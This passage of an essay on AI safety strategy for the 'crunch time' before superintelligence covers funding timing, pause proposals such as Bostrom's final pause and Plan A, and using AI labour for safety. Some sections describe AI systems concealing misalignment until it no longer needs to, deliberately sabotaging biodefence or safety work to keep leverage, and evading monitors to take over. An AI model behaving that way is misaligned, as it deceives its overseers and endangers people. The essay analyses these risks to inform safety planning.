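On the 2022 assumption, the rate has risen from under 3 per cent to near the top of Cook and Corlouer's range. If the donors now intend half their money for AI, which is possible given how their priorities have changed, the current rate is about 10 per cent. All these rates are probably somewhat too high, because some of the money comes from other donors and many commitments cover several years, such as the $68 million over three years that Coefficient Giving recently recommended for the research group Epoch AI.

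Other funders are growing too. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of published figures and best guesses, lists about $550 million in grants for 2025 and projects about $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double counting. The adviser Longview Philanthropy accounts for $350 million of the 2026 figure, up from $60 million. The OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025, accounts for $250 million.

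Coefficient Giving's two main reasons for its own increase are that transformative AI may come within a few years and that many new donors may be on the way. It considers money that organisations receive today worth more than money they receive in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. In the two-period example, that makes k less than 1, so even a funder certain to recognise crunch time should hold back less than half of its money.

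### MacAskill's case for waiting

In 2026 Will MacAskill argued for almost the opposite policy. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a conversation between MacAskill and Davidson, argues that large donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion. Investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times by then. Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) suggests that donors could also spend the money on AI labour, which would avoid the difficulty of hiring people.

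In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away about 5 per cent of their budget before the end of 2029. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* puts the figure at 30 to 50 per cent. Under the formula from the two-period example, holding back 95 per cent is right only if q²k is 19. Late money must be 19 times as productive if the donor is certain to recognise crunch time, and 76 times as productive if the chance is one in two. Holding back 50 to 70 per cent requires q²k of only 1 to 2.3.

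The reply's main argument is that other donors' money will grow too. A donor who gives $1 billion now might provide half of a year's philanthropic funding. If the donor waits until that money becomes $10 billion, other donors' AI shares will have grown just as much, and total funding might be $1 trillion a year. The donor's contribution would fall from half of the total to a hundredth.

Measuring impact by a donor's share of total spending overstates the loss from waiting. By that measure, nothing would improve if every donor doubled their giving. With square-root returns to total spending, the $1 billion now does about 2.6 times as much good as the $10 billion later. With Cook's lower returns to research, it does nearly ten times as much. Giving now is still better unless AI labour or better opportunities make each later dollar several times more effective.

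The new money is real, but the amount is uncertain. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, estimated the next wave of funding at $40 billion a year and tied it to two stock market listings. Anthropic has since listed its shares. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity. Good Ventures is responding to the same prospect in global health by bringing grants forward, partly because it expects many more donors later (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*).

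The writer Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher about MacAskill's plan, arguing that by the time the money is ready, humanity will either have lost or be winning and have plenty of funding. A commenter on *Contra MacAskill* defended MacAskill, who thinks that futures in which humanity survives differ enormously in how good they are. If so, money could still do a lot after the danger of extinction has passed. Dickens's model and Cook and Corlouer's differ in a similar way in how they treat leftover money.

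Even a donor who agrees with MacAskill has to be able to spend the money when the time comes. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes dozens of philanthropists hoping to spend tens of billions of dollars within several years, with very few advisers who can find projects for them. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient has 70 staff working on AI safety. To give away $10 billion in six months, they would have to work at 20 times their 2026 pace. AI might do much of the vetting by then, but MacAskill also worries that people learn to give well only by trying one thing after another in the real world, and that AI labour can't speed this up. Donors who make large grants now will at least have some of that experience by then.

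A reserve can also shrink just when its owner wants to spend it. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose about 80 per cent of their value within two years. One person who replied got an estimate of 10 per cent from Claude, and said their own guess would have been higher, if anything. Chen suspects that the big AI safety funders are heavily invested in AI. Another reply suggested that such a loss may not matter, because money is less useful if AI has stalled. That is reasonable for research on preventing an AI takeover, which would become less urgent, but wrong for anyone who hopes to pass laws after a crash. Their best opportunity would come when their donors were poorest, so they should ask for the money now or keep their reserve in something other than AI shares.

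## Saving delay for the end, and proposals to lengthen the period, 2023–2026

A grant does little good if its recipients have only weeks to work, so some planners want to save delay as well as money. They think an extra month is more useful shortly before the most dangerous AI systems arrive than years earlier, and that anyone with a limited ability to slow AI down should therefore use it late.

In *Slowing AI* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman asked what extra time is good for, what is different near the end, and whether slowing down now uses up the chance to slow down later.

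With extra time, researchers can study safety, governments can write rules, and the field can recruit. Companies and officials may also come to see the danger more accurately and act on what they believe. Developers can use extra time to make a particular system safe only at the end, once that system exists. Safety researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the money, time or performance a developer gives up to do this.

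Near the end, researchers will have better systems to study, as Tyre had noted. The field will probably be larger, and governments may already be trying to act. But more people will be competing for influence, and the world may be changing much faster. Stein-Perlman concluded that, roughly speaking, time near the end is more valuable, though how much more is unclear and depends on the goal. Recruiting is probably an exception, since recruits need years to become useful.

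Many of these differences depend on whether people realise they are near the end. If officials don't realise this, an extra month won't make them write rules any faster. Safety researchers would still benefit from studying more powerful models.

### A lead can be used only once

Stein-Perlman thought slowing AI now mostly doesn't prevent people from slowing it later. A law that slows AI this year probably makes a similar law more likely next year. The exception is a developer's lead, which shrinks if the developer pauses now. If the front-runner is six months ahead and stops for four months this year, its rivals close the gap to two months. When it reaches the critical system, it can stop for only two months before they catch up.

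Policies therefore differ in how much of the leaders' lead they preserve for later. A temporary ban on very large training runs stops the leaders while everyone else catches up. Making computing power more expensive slows all developers about equally, so the leaders keep their lead, and it grows in calendar time. If all progress takes 25 per cent longer, a six-month lead becomes seven and a half months. Restricting the spread of ideas slows the followers most.

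### Going faster now to go slower later

If time near the end is valuable enough, it could even make sense to reach AGI sooner. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, a 2023 forum post by two people outside OpenAI, reconstructs such an argument from the writings of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, though neither of the two fully accepted it.

The argument relies on the idea of a compute overhang, computing power that developers could use to train AI but haven't yet. If they stop training large models while factories go on making chips, the overhang grows, and the first developer to start again can make a sudden jump in capability. If developers use chips as they arrive, they reach AGI sooner, but a sudden jump is less likely. The post also suggests that coordination was easier in 2023, when there were few leading developers, all Western and most openly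 worried about AI risk.

The trade is worthwhile only if time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. The post gives three reasons to think it is: researchers can then experiment on very powerful systems, governments tend to regulate things they can already see, and the public learns to live with AI by using it.

One reader of the post guessed that a six-month pause now would mean three fewer months later. Another thought that time during takeoff was roughly ten times as valuable for alignment research as time beforehand. If both are right, the pause gains six months now but loses the equivalent of 30 such months later. If late time is only twice as valuable, the pause breaks even.

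Another reader objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology. A reply described two equally likely worlds. In one, takeoff is fast and alignment is hard, and acceleration by AI companies cuts humanity's chance of survival from 1 per cent to zero. In the other, acceleration raises that chance from 5 to 50 per cent. The average chance of survival is 25 per cent with acceleration and 3 per cent without. Nearly all of the difference comes from the 50 per cent figure, a guess for which the reply gives no evidence.

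The argument also looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2023. Developers have moved quickly, but at the end of November OpenAI was still only proposing that they agree on limits. Serious plans for a slowdown now also have to include China.

### Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case for a late pause. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," means getting to AGI quickly, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

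Bostrom takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people alive today, and leaves future generations for later work. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, so he compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. If the choice is between launching it now and never, launching gives them a longer life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97 per cent.

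People can also wait while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting a year costs each of them about a 1 in 40 chance of dying first. In the basic version, they should launch once the risk has fallen to

P = (m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and k is how fast safety work shrinks the risk. If the risk shrinks by a tenth each year, k is about 0.105 and P is about 19 per cent. People facing a 20 per cent risk should then wait about eight months, and people facing a 50 per cent risk should wait a little over nine years.

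Later versions also allow for impatience, a better quality of life after AGI and a dislike of gambling with one's life. The version most relevant to crunch time lets the speed of safety research vary. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they can study AGI itself, they cut the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for 0.3 years, then 25 per cent a year for another year, and much more slowly after that.

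In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, AGI is five years away and safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year until then. The table shows the best final pause for two levels of initial risk. The risks in the second and fourth columns follow from the same rates.

| Risk today | Risk when AGI is ready | Best final pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12% | 3.6 months | 8% |
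| 50% | 30% | 1.3 years | 15% |

If the people in the 20 per cent case could also choose when AGI arrives, they should build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch four years sooner, with a risk of about 10 per cent instead of 8.

Bostrom also adds safety tests, which riskier systems are more likely to fail. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a date. He notes that the tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

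### How a pause can go wrong

Bostrom warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, and AI could then advance explosively when it ends. A short pause could also turn into a permanent ban.

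He finds it relatively attractive for a front-runner to use up its own lead, because that needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. But he also says it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is a few months. A front-runner with a three-month lead can't take even the 3.6-month pause on its own.

### Objections to a short final pause

Most people care about more than how long they and their contemporaries live. Many want their grandchildren to have children, and would count human extinction as a much greater loss than the deaths of everyone now alive. Suppose other dangers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, safe superintelligence would remove them, and the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and shrinks by a tenth each year. Someone who cares only whether humanity survives should then wait about 29 years, compared with about eight months in Bostrom's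 basic model. Bostrom acknowledges that very long delays can be best on a view that includes future generations, and says his paper doesn't by itself support any policy.

The length of the pause also depends heavily on assumptions about how research will go. Pauses of 3.6 months and 1.3 years recur in his results because he assumed that progress would slow at those points (after 0.3 years, then after another year). If the fastest stage lasted a year, the best pause in the 20 per cent case would also be about a year. How long that stage will last is unknown, because nobody has yet studied a finished AGI.

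Kokotajlo, who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks a few months will probably be too short. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he says a misaligned AI may understand its situation and hide its misalignment until it no longer needs to. Developers may also have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence to redo some training, and each stop takes time. Bostrom's tests don't cover deliberate concealment, because his model assumes a dangerous system is always more likely to fail them than a safe one.

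### Plan A: a decade instead of a few months

If a few months is too short, people could try to lengthen the period. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post suggested looking in advance for ways to do this. The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario also known as Plan A, which Axios' *First look* (2026) covered on 9 July 2026. It describes what its authors think governments should do, though they give it, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

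In the scenario, the United States and China agree to forbid rapid intelligence explosions, and superintelligence then arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Developers publish their research so that others can check its safety and catch up, and several companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* how each country would check on the other. AI chips come from a few factories, and most chips sit in data centres too large to hide. The two governments would trace about 98.5 per cent of existing chips, move them to licensed sites and let each other's inspectors in. They would then raise a shared limit on AI ability. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it, at roughly the level of the best human experts, and have huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment under guard. If alignment remained unsolved,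 the pause could continue.

An agreement could also collapse. By then the world would have many more chips, and Kokotajlo estimates that a new race might start with ten or even a hundred times the computing power. Plan A therefore requires that each side be able to destroy the data centres built since the deal, either with a remote switch or because they are in third countries, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

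That danger is also a reason not to wait too long. Alexander points out that arms control treaties between the US and Russia lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country that hid 1.5 per cent of the chips might build a dangerous AI in a little over a decade. Better algorithms could eventually let people do the same on university hardware.

Plan A would lengthen crunch time, but change would still be rapid. A body that decides once a quarter could make about 40 decisions in a decade, compared with four to eight in a year or two. However, the economy would roughly double every year, and by 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans would have jobs, so each decision would have to deal with far more change than usual.

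*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, by Mowshowitz, collects the main objections. The journalist Timothy Lee finds the premise implausible, and Mowshowitz agrees that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose the plan. Others doubt that either government would sign. Nate Soares of MIRI expects people and AIs working together on alignment to converge on wrong answers and proceed anyway. But he doesn't think an attempt would necessarily be fatal, because it might produce evidence that persuades governments to shut AI development down completely.

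A critic on the forum where the AI Futures Project announced the scenario worried that open research would spread a much more efficient way of training AI, which people could then run on modest hardware. Keeping such a discovery secret between the two governments wouldn't solve the problem because, as another commenter replied, each could then use it without the other's knowledge. Plan A includes measures to slow progress in algorithms, so the disagreement is about whether they would be enough.

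Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if governments adopt the plan. Given the 5 to 20 per cent chance of adoption, there is a 4 to 17 per cent chance that something like Plan A happens and avoids catastrophe.

### Limits that rise in steps

AI companies have proposed something less drastic. In September, Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported Altman's view that pacing AI doesn't mean stopping it. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, and developers could pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were good enough.

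Limits on AI models require some way to tell when a model has reached them. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that Jakub Pachocki suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a perplexity of eight means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options. Developers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss.

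Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. His priority is to avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes a model capable, developers could game it, and the limit would give them a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning.

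Reinforcement learning is the later stage of training in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Perplexity measures the model before that stage, so a developer could stay within the limit while using reinforcement learning to make its AI more capable.

Vladimir Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52 per cent as fast as the best models overall. If leading developers' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, stretching a two-year crunch to just under four years. The estimate's range of 35 to 75 per cent gives 2.7 to 5.7 years. Developers would probably progress faster than this under a real cap, because they would move money and staff into whatever the cap didn't cover.

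The writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, reads the proposal as a way of having no limits at all. That is too harsh if developers stop at a limit until they can show that their safeguards work, but it would be fair if each company judged its own safeguards and the limit rose whenever a company was ready to pass it. Outside checks would help, and Anthropic plans to have independent evaluators working inside the company, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

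### Who has to recognise the right moment

All of these proposals depend on somebody judging a situation correctly, but they don't all depend on spotting the last few months before superintelligence.

| Proposal | What somebody has to recognise |
|---|---|
| A front-runner uses up its lead | That this is the critical model, and how far behind its rivals are |
| Bostrom's final pause | That AGI is ready, before anyone deploys it fully |
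| Faster now, slower later | That developers will still be able to slow down during takeoff |
| Plan A | That an intelligence explosion is close enough to justify a deal |
| Rising limits | That a model has reached a limit, and that the safeguards are good enough |
| International halt | When it is safe to start again |

A front-runner that saves its lead for the end depends most on recognising when the end has come. Suppose it has a six-month lead and expects to build four models, any of which could be the critical one. It can spend all six months on the critical model if it can tell which one that is, but only about six weeks if it can't tell and divides the time equally. Reaching a correct judgement may also use up some of the lead. If a company with a three-month lead takes two months to decide, it has one month left.

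Bostrom's pause has a similar weakness. He says in a footnote that superintelligence may arrive through a series of improvements and releases rather than a single launch. He expects his general points to still apply, and the trade-off between deaths now and risk later probably does. It is less clear that a developer could correctly time a 3.6-month pause within a gradual process.

Plan A needs governments to act early, though it doesn't need anyone to identify the last few months. It describes a 2028 American election that is largely about AI, after which a new president chooses a plan in 2029. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research, which the plan is meant to prevent, is the end of 2028, so on his forecast there is about an even chance that it happens before the new president takes office. Alexander also says the equipment for monitoring data centres would take one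 to two years to get ready. Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, which would at least allow work to begin before the two countries have a deal.

Rising limits replace one difficult judgement with several smaller ones. Companies can agree on a number in advance, so nobody has to declare that crunch time has begun. The companies still have to decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and an AI that hides its faults makes this as hard for them as it would be for Bostrom's front-runner. But a mistake at a low limit should do less damage because the AI is weaker.

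A halt could begin at any time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes halting the development of superintelligence until people can build it safely. The paper acknowledges that the US would give up its technological lead, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments would have to accept these drawbacks while the danger was still in dispute, and they could also lift the halt too late. By Bostrom's figures, about 62 million people die each year, some of whom superintelligence might have saved. But governments that wait too long can still lift the halt the following year, whereas a front-runner may have no lead left by the time it decides to pause.

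## Using AI labour inside the window

The usefulness of a pause depends on the work done during it. Human researchers may not get enough done in a few months, so the leading AI companies plan to have AI do much of the work.

Ajeya Cotra examined that plan in her October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, published in February 2026. In her account, crunch time begins when AI has automated all or nearly all of the research that improves AI at one or more leading companies, and ends when a superintelligence exists that nobody can control. She thinks this period might last about 12 months if nobody slows things down, though she also mentions six months and two years.

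AI might not be very dangerous at the start of this window, but AI progress that would otherwise have taken 10, 20 or even 30 years could follow within a year or two.

### Counting from an event

Tyre defines "final crunch time" by counting back from transformative AI, so nobody can tell when it has begun without knowing when it will end. Cotra's version begins with something a company could observe in its own research.

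A plan tied to an event also differs from one based on the calendar. Cotra expects AI that beats the best human experts at any task they can do from a computer in the early 2030s. If a foundation therefore schedules its emergency spending for 2031, the money will come three years late if AI research is fully automated in 2028, and five years early if that takes until 2036. A foundation that waits for the event avoids both mistakes, as long as somebody tells it that the event has happened. It can also adjust if governments slow AI down, because the window will then end later too.

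The starting event is hard to define. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar threshold, which a model reaches if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five, or if AI progress runs at twice its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, and admits that it has been hard to define. One difficulty was the case where AI is doing a great deal of the research but overall progress isn't speeding up because other sources of progress are shrinking, which Anthropic decided not to count.

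### What the AI would work on

By default, companies will use most of their AI labour to make better AI. Cotra wants them to shift as much of it as they can into work that protects people from the next generation of systems.

Alignment is the most obvious use. AI that people can rely on would help them align and manage its successors, which would then help with the generation after that. AI could also find and fix security flaws in power grids and weapons systems before attackers find them with similar AI. In biodefence, it could help detect new pathogens, develop treatments and, with robots, manufacture protective equipment quickly.

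Cotra also hopes that AI could help people reason together and negotiate. It might find policies that many people would accept, or terms on which the United States and China could both agree to slow down. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised the other problems on Forethought's list, such as how to avoid locking society into one set of values too early. Cotra would treat many of these as the single problem of helping people think clearly and reach compromises.

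Cotra grants that many people who worry about AI dismiss the plan to use it to solve the problems it creates, because that sounds circular. She replies that people have done the same with earlier technologies. For example, cars made drive-by shootings possible, but the police got cars too. The comparison is fair, but the police had decades to adapt to cars, and there might be a year to adapt to superintelligence.

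This work doesn't obviously have to wait for crunch time, and Cotra thinks people should use AI for defence as soon as it is any good at it. She ties the plan to the window partly because there will then be too little time for projects with long lead times, and partly because AI will by then be very good at AI research, so people can use it to fill the gaps in its own abilities. If the available models are poor at biodefence or moral philosophy, human researchers or AI systems could train better ones.

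That second reason is a good one for expecting AI labour to become much more useful inside the window. But training AI to be better at biodefence still improves AI, and some of what the researchers learn will probably help them build more dangerous systems.

### Pausing by degrees

Cotra hopes the world will slow down at the start of the window, since she thinks 12 months is far too short. She argues that a pause doesn't have to be all or nothing. If companies carry on as normal, nearly all AI labour goes into improving AI and making more chips, while in a complete pause none does. Companies could choose any share in between, and the labour they redirect from these tasks would do the useful work during the pause.

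The table gives a rough estimate of how much time this would gain, assuming a window of 12 months at full speed and that every developer moves the same share of its labour. In the middle column, halving the labour halves the speed of progress. In the last column, speed depends on the square root of labour, so halving the labour cuts speed by only about 30 per cent.

| Share of AI labour still improving AI | Length of window if speed is proportional to labour | Length of window with square-root returns |
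|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12 months | 12 months |
| 50% | 24 months | 17 months |
| 10% | 10 years | 38 months |
| 1% | 100 years | 10 years |

Cotra would like the window to be at least ten times as long. With square-root returns, that would require developers to move 99 per cent of their AI labour to protective work. Moving half would lengthen the window by only five months, to 17, but half of all AI labour would then be working on protection throughout, which may matter far more than the delay.

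She would also prefer ten years of gradual progress to a ten-year pause followed by a jump in capabilities. A slightly more capable model might be much better at biodefence and still be easy to control, so it could be worth developing.

Others have since turned the idea into policy proposals. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests identifying in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be too risky. If companies crossed a threshold, governments would give them incentives to move resources into spreading AI through the economy, or into making AI research and society safer. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts the share of its computing power that goes to capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent and uses 51 per cent to serve customers, leaving 29 per cent for everything else, including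 safety. Both proposals could slow AI down considerably without producing much extra safety work, because a company could use the freed resources to serve more customers.

Companies could also free up computing power for safety research by giving customers less. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. Unlike taking power from capabilities research, taking it from customers doesn't delay more advanced AI. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 per cent, moving power from customers to safety research early on cuts it to 51 per cent, and if the chance is 25 per cent, the same move cuts it to 14 per cent. Taking power from capabilities research as well lowers the risk by at most one more percentage point.

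That last result is surprising, and it depends on how much each unit of computing power improves safety, which nobody has measured. Still, a company that fears its rivals too much to slow its research could do a lot more safety work by selling less.

### A window in time and a range of ability

The plan needs AI to become very useful for safety before it becomes uncontrollable, with at least six months or so in between even if nobody slows down. People also have to notice the window approaching. If AI passed some threshold and became superintelligent within days or weeks, Cotra thinks people probably wouldn't notice until it was too late.

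In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. One drives an intelligence explosion. In the other, AI that people can use safely helps them make the next system safe, measure its risks and hold back when they need to. People have to keep the second loop ahead of the first, or use it to slow the first down.

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI can greatly improve safety but, given the precautions in place, has no realistic way to disempower humanity. People would try to reach it, stay there as long as possible and use AI to do a huge amount of safety work.

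The sweet spot is a range of AI ability, while Cotra's window is a period of time, and the two may not coincide. AI might become good enough to help negotiators long before it can automate AI research, in which case people should start using it for negotiation before crunch time. Or AI might already be too dangerous by the time it automates research, in which case it would not be in the sweet spot at any point in Cotra's 12 months. Better precautions, such as stronger computer security, would widen the range, and faster progress would shorten the time AI spends in it.

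If people can hold AI back for only a limited time, Carlsmith sees a case for doing it in the sweet spot, because they can then put AI to good use in every month of the delay. But like Stein-Perlman, he points out that early restraint could make later restraint easier. He also thinks people are right to distrust anyone who races towards disaster while promising to stop at the last second.

Some people reject the whole approach. Carlsmith reports that, as of early 2024, MIRI's leaders thought humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make people smarter. They disagree with Carlsmith about whether any AI will be both strong enough to help and weak enough to be safe. He isn't certain one will be, but thinks it would be foolish to give up on such a powerful tool before seriously trying to use it. That seems right, provided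 the attempt doesn't become an excuse for building dangerous systems sooner, a worry he also lists.

### Abilities in the wrong order

A reader of Carlsmith's essay complained that it treats AI ability as a single dimension, and Carlsmith accepts that this is a simplification. It hides one of the likelier ways for the plan to fail, which is that AI might be brilliant at AI research and mediocre at everything else.

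Cotra imagines AI systems that are good only at helping later models learn from less data. In this scenario, everyone can see that crunch time has begun and that perhaps six months remain, but the systems can't help with anything people need. Then the systems find a new method, almost by blind search, that produces a general superintelligence.

A milder version of this already exists. Cotra's friends who do machine learning research got far more help from AI in 2025 than she did with grant decisions and what she calls "weird thinking". Companies can easily train a model to write code, because they can check whether the code runs. They can also train it to write plans that look good to a reader. Training it to manage thousands of people and robots for a year is much harder, because the feedback takes so long to arrive. So AI might design an excellent device for stopping a pandemic but not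 be able to help manufacture ten billion of them.

Much safety research resembles ordinary machine learning research, so AI may be able to help with alignment before it can help with moral philosophy, policy and negotiation. Harmful abilities could also arrive before protective ones. A specialised model might be able to design new viruses before any model can work out how to stop them, which requires a broader knowledge of medicine and society.

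### AI that works against the plan

The AI doing this work might try to undermine it. Wiblin suggested this was mainly a problem for alignment research, but Cotra disagreed. An AI that aimed to take power later might do poor work on biodefence, so that it could still threaten people with a disease. It might also avoid helping people reason better, because they might realise that it couldn't be trusted.

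Carlsmith separates deliberate sabotage from the simpler problem that people may not be able to tell good safety research from bad. Even an honest AI could produce convincing work with a mistake that nobody knows enough to find.

Researchers are developing ways to monitor AI they don't trust and limit the damage it can do. Checking everything the AI does slows the work down, but leaving it unchecked gives it a chance to take over. Cotra is fairly optimistic that such safeguards will work on early systems that aren't far beyond human ability. If they fail, she hopes that companies will have to disclose the failure and that the news will persuade governments to slow AI down. Even then, people would have to solve the remaining problems without AI's help.

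### Work that more labour can't speed up

Some work takes time no matter how much AI labour is available. Factories have to make protective equipment and doctors have to test treatments. AI might draft an excellent treaty between the US and China, but people from both countries would probably still have to meet, argue about it and ratify it.

Deep theory is limited by what Ord called serial depth. A hundred AIs can search for the next insight in parallel, but they can't reach the insights that depend on it until one of them finds it.

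Suppose a biodefence project would take human teams five years, including one year of building and testing that can't be sped up. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take a year, which is the whole of Cotra's window. This is a strong reason to start such projects before the window opens.

### A hundred out of 100,000

Cotra thinks that if the plan fails, the most likely reason is that the companies won't carry it out. By the time AI has automated research, each will be under enormous pressure to stay ahead of the others. A company might have AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very capable people and put the equivalent of only 100 on safety.

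The labour of 100 researchers could still be more than the company's human safety staff provide. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggests that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. But it is only 0.1 per cent of the company's total AI labour. Over a 12-month window, the company would get 100 researcher-years of safety work. If all the developers moved half of their AI labour to safety and the window grew to 17 months, as in the square-root example, the company would get about 71,000 researcher-years.

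A company without a plan for moving its labour could also lose much of the window to arguments about how to do it. Cotra doubts that a large company can change direction suddenly. She would like companies to steadily raise the share of AI labour they put into safety as AI improves, so that the last increase is small.

Governments could require a minimum share for safety research, but officials would have to decide what counts, and Cotra thinks they lack the technical staff to check it. A private agreement between companies might break competition law. Dean and Larsen suggest restricting capabilities research instead. Companies would log all their computing work for auditors. Even if companies tried to cheat, auditors could keep errors to about 6 per cent, but only with extra safeguards on the basic scheme. This would make a slowdown easier to enforce, but it wouldn't require anyone to spend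 the freed computing power on safety.

### Clymer's fictional developer

Early in 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, wrote a plan for a company that really would make the switch. The fictional company, Magma, is within a few months of the leaders. Its only goal is to prevent a takeover by AI or by a small group of people using AI.

At first Magma builds more capable AI about as fast as it can, giving up no more than 5 per cent of its speed for safety. It spends most of its safety budget on preparation, which includes warning people about the risks, protecting its models from theft and working out how to get reliable safety research from AI. Clymer argues that current systems aren't very dangerous and that most safety progress will come late. If AI makes safety research ten times as fast for eight months, researchers get more than six years of progress, but they will waste much of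 it if nobody has worked out how to judge the results.

Magma changes course when AI makes software research about three times as fast. It then has three options:

- If other developers might agree to a long pause, it always tries for that.
- If they won't, and Magma is among the leaders, it carries on until it can hand its research over to AI that is at least as capable and trustworthy as its own staff.
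- If it is falling behind, it stops competing and puts its computing power and people into safety and public warnings while it still has some influence.

Clymer calls the threefold figure fairly arbitrary, and estimates that it would probably speed up overall AI progress by about 50%. Magma would therefore change course before it met Anthropic's threshold, which requires progress to double. But the plan requires the sort of sharp turn that Cotra doubts large companies can make. Carlsmith's suspicion of last-second braking also applies, since Magma would have spent years hiring and raising money to go fast. Clymer's plan is useful as a description of what a company with no other aims might do, but a real company with shareholders would probably need to start changing course earlier.

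### What the companies have committed to

When Wiblin asked Cotra whether AI companies had the same plan as she did, she said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect to rely increasingly on AI to make later AI safe, although some are more explicit than others about a crunch. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, none of the three companies had promised to redirect any particular share of their AI labour.

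Anthropic's current policy doesn't give a share either. For the point at which AI automates research, the company plans ambitious security projects, detailed records of its AI development that AI will check for signs of trouble, and regular tests of its models' behaviour. It also plans to publish reports on the risks and have outside experts review them. One senior employee is responsible for making sure this work has "sufficient resources", but the policy doesn't specify an amount.

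If Anthropic has a model that has reached the threshold, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Cotra expects the leading companies to be within about a month of one another when the window opens, in which case the promise wouldn't apply. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' safety measures if they all have strong ones, and says it would consider pausing in other cases.

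In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic says it is plausible that AI will automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its safety goals by then, but it is not aiming to complete a broad upgrade of its security until July 2027.

OpenAI once had the most explicit version of the plan. The goal of its former "superalignment" team, which Carlsmith quotes, was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. In 2023 OpenAI promised this work a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. It broke up the team the following year, so even a specific pledge doesn't guarantee much.

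The companies now have a good deal of AI labour to redirect. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 working days of effort from AI agents for each day of human work. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the human staff's total working time.

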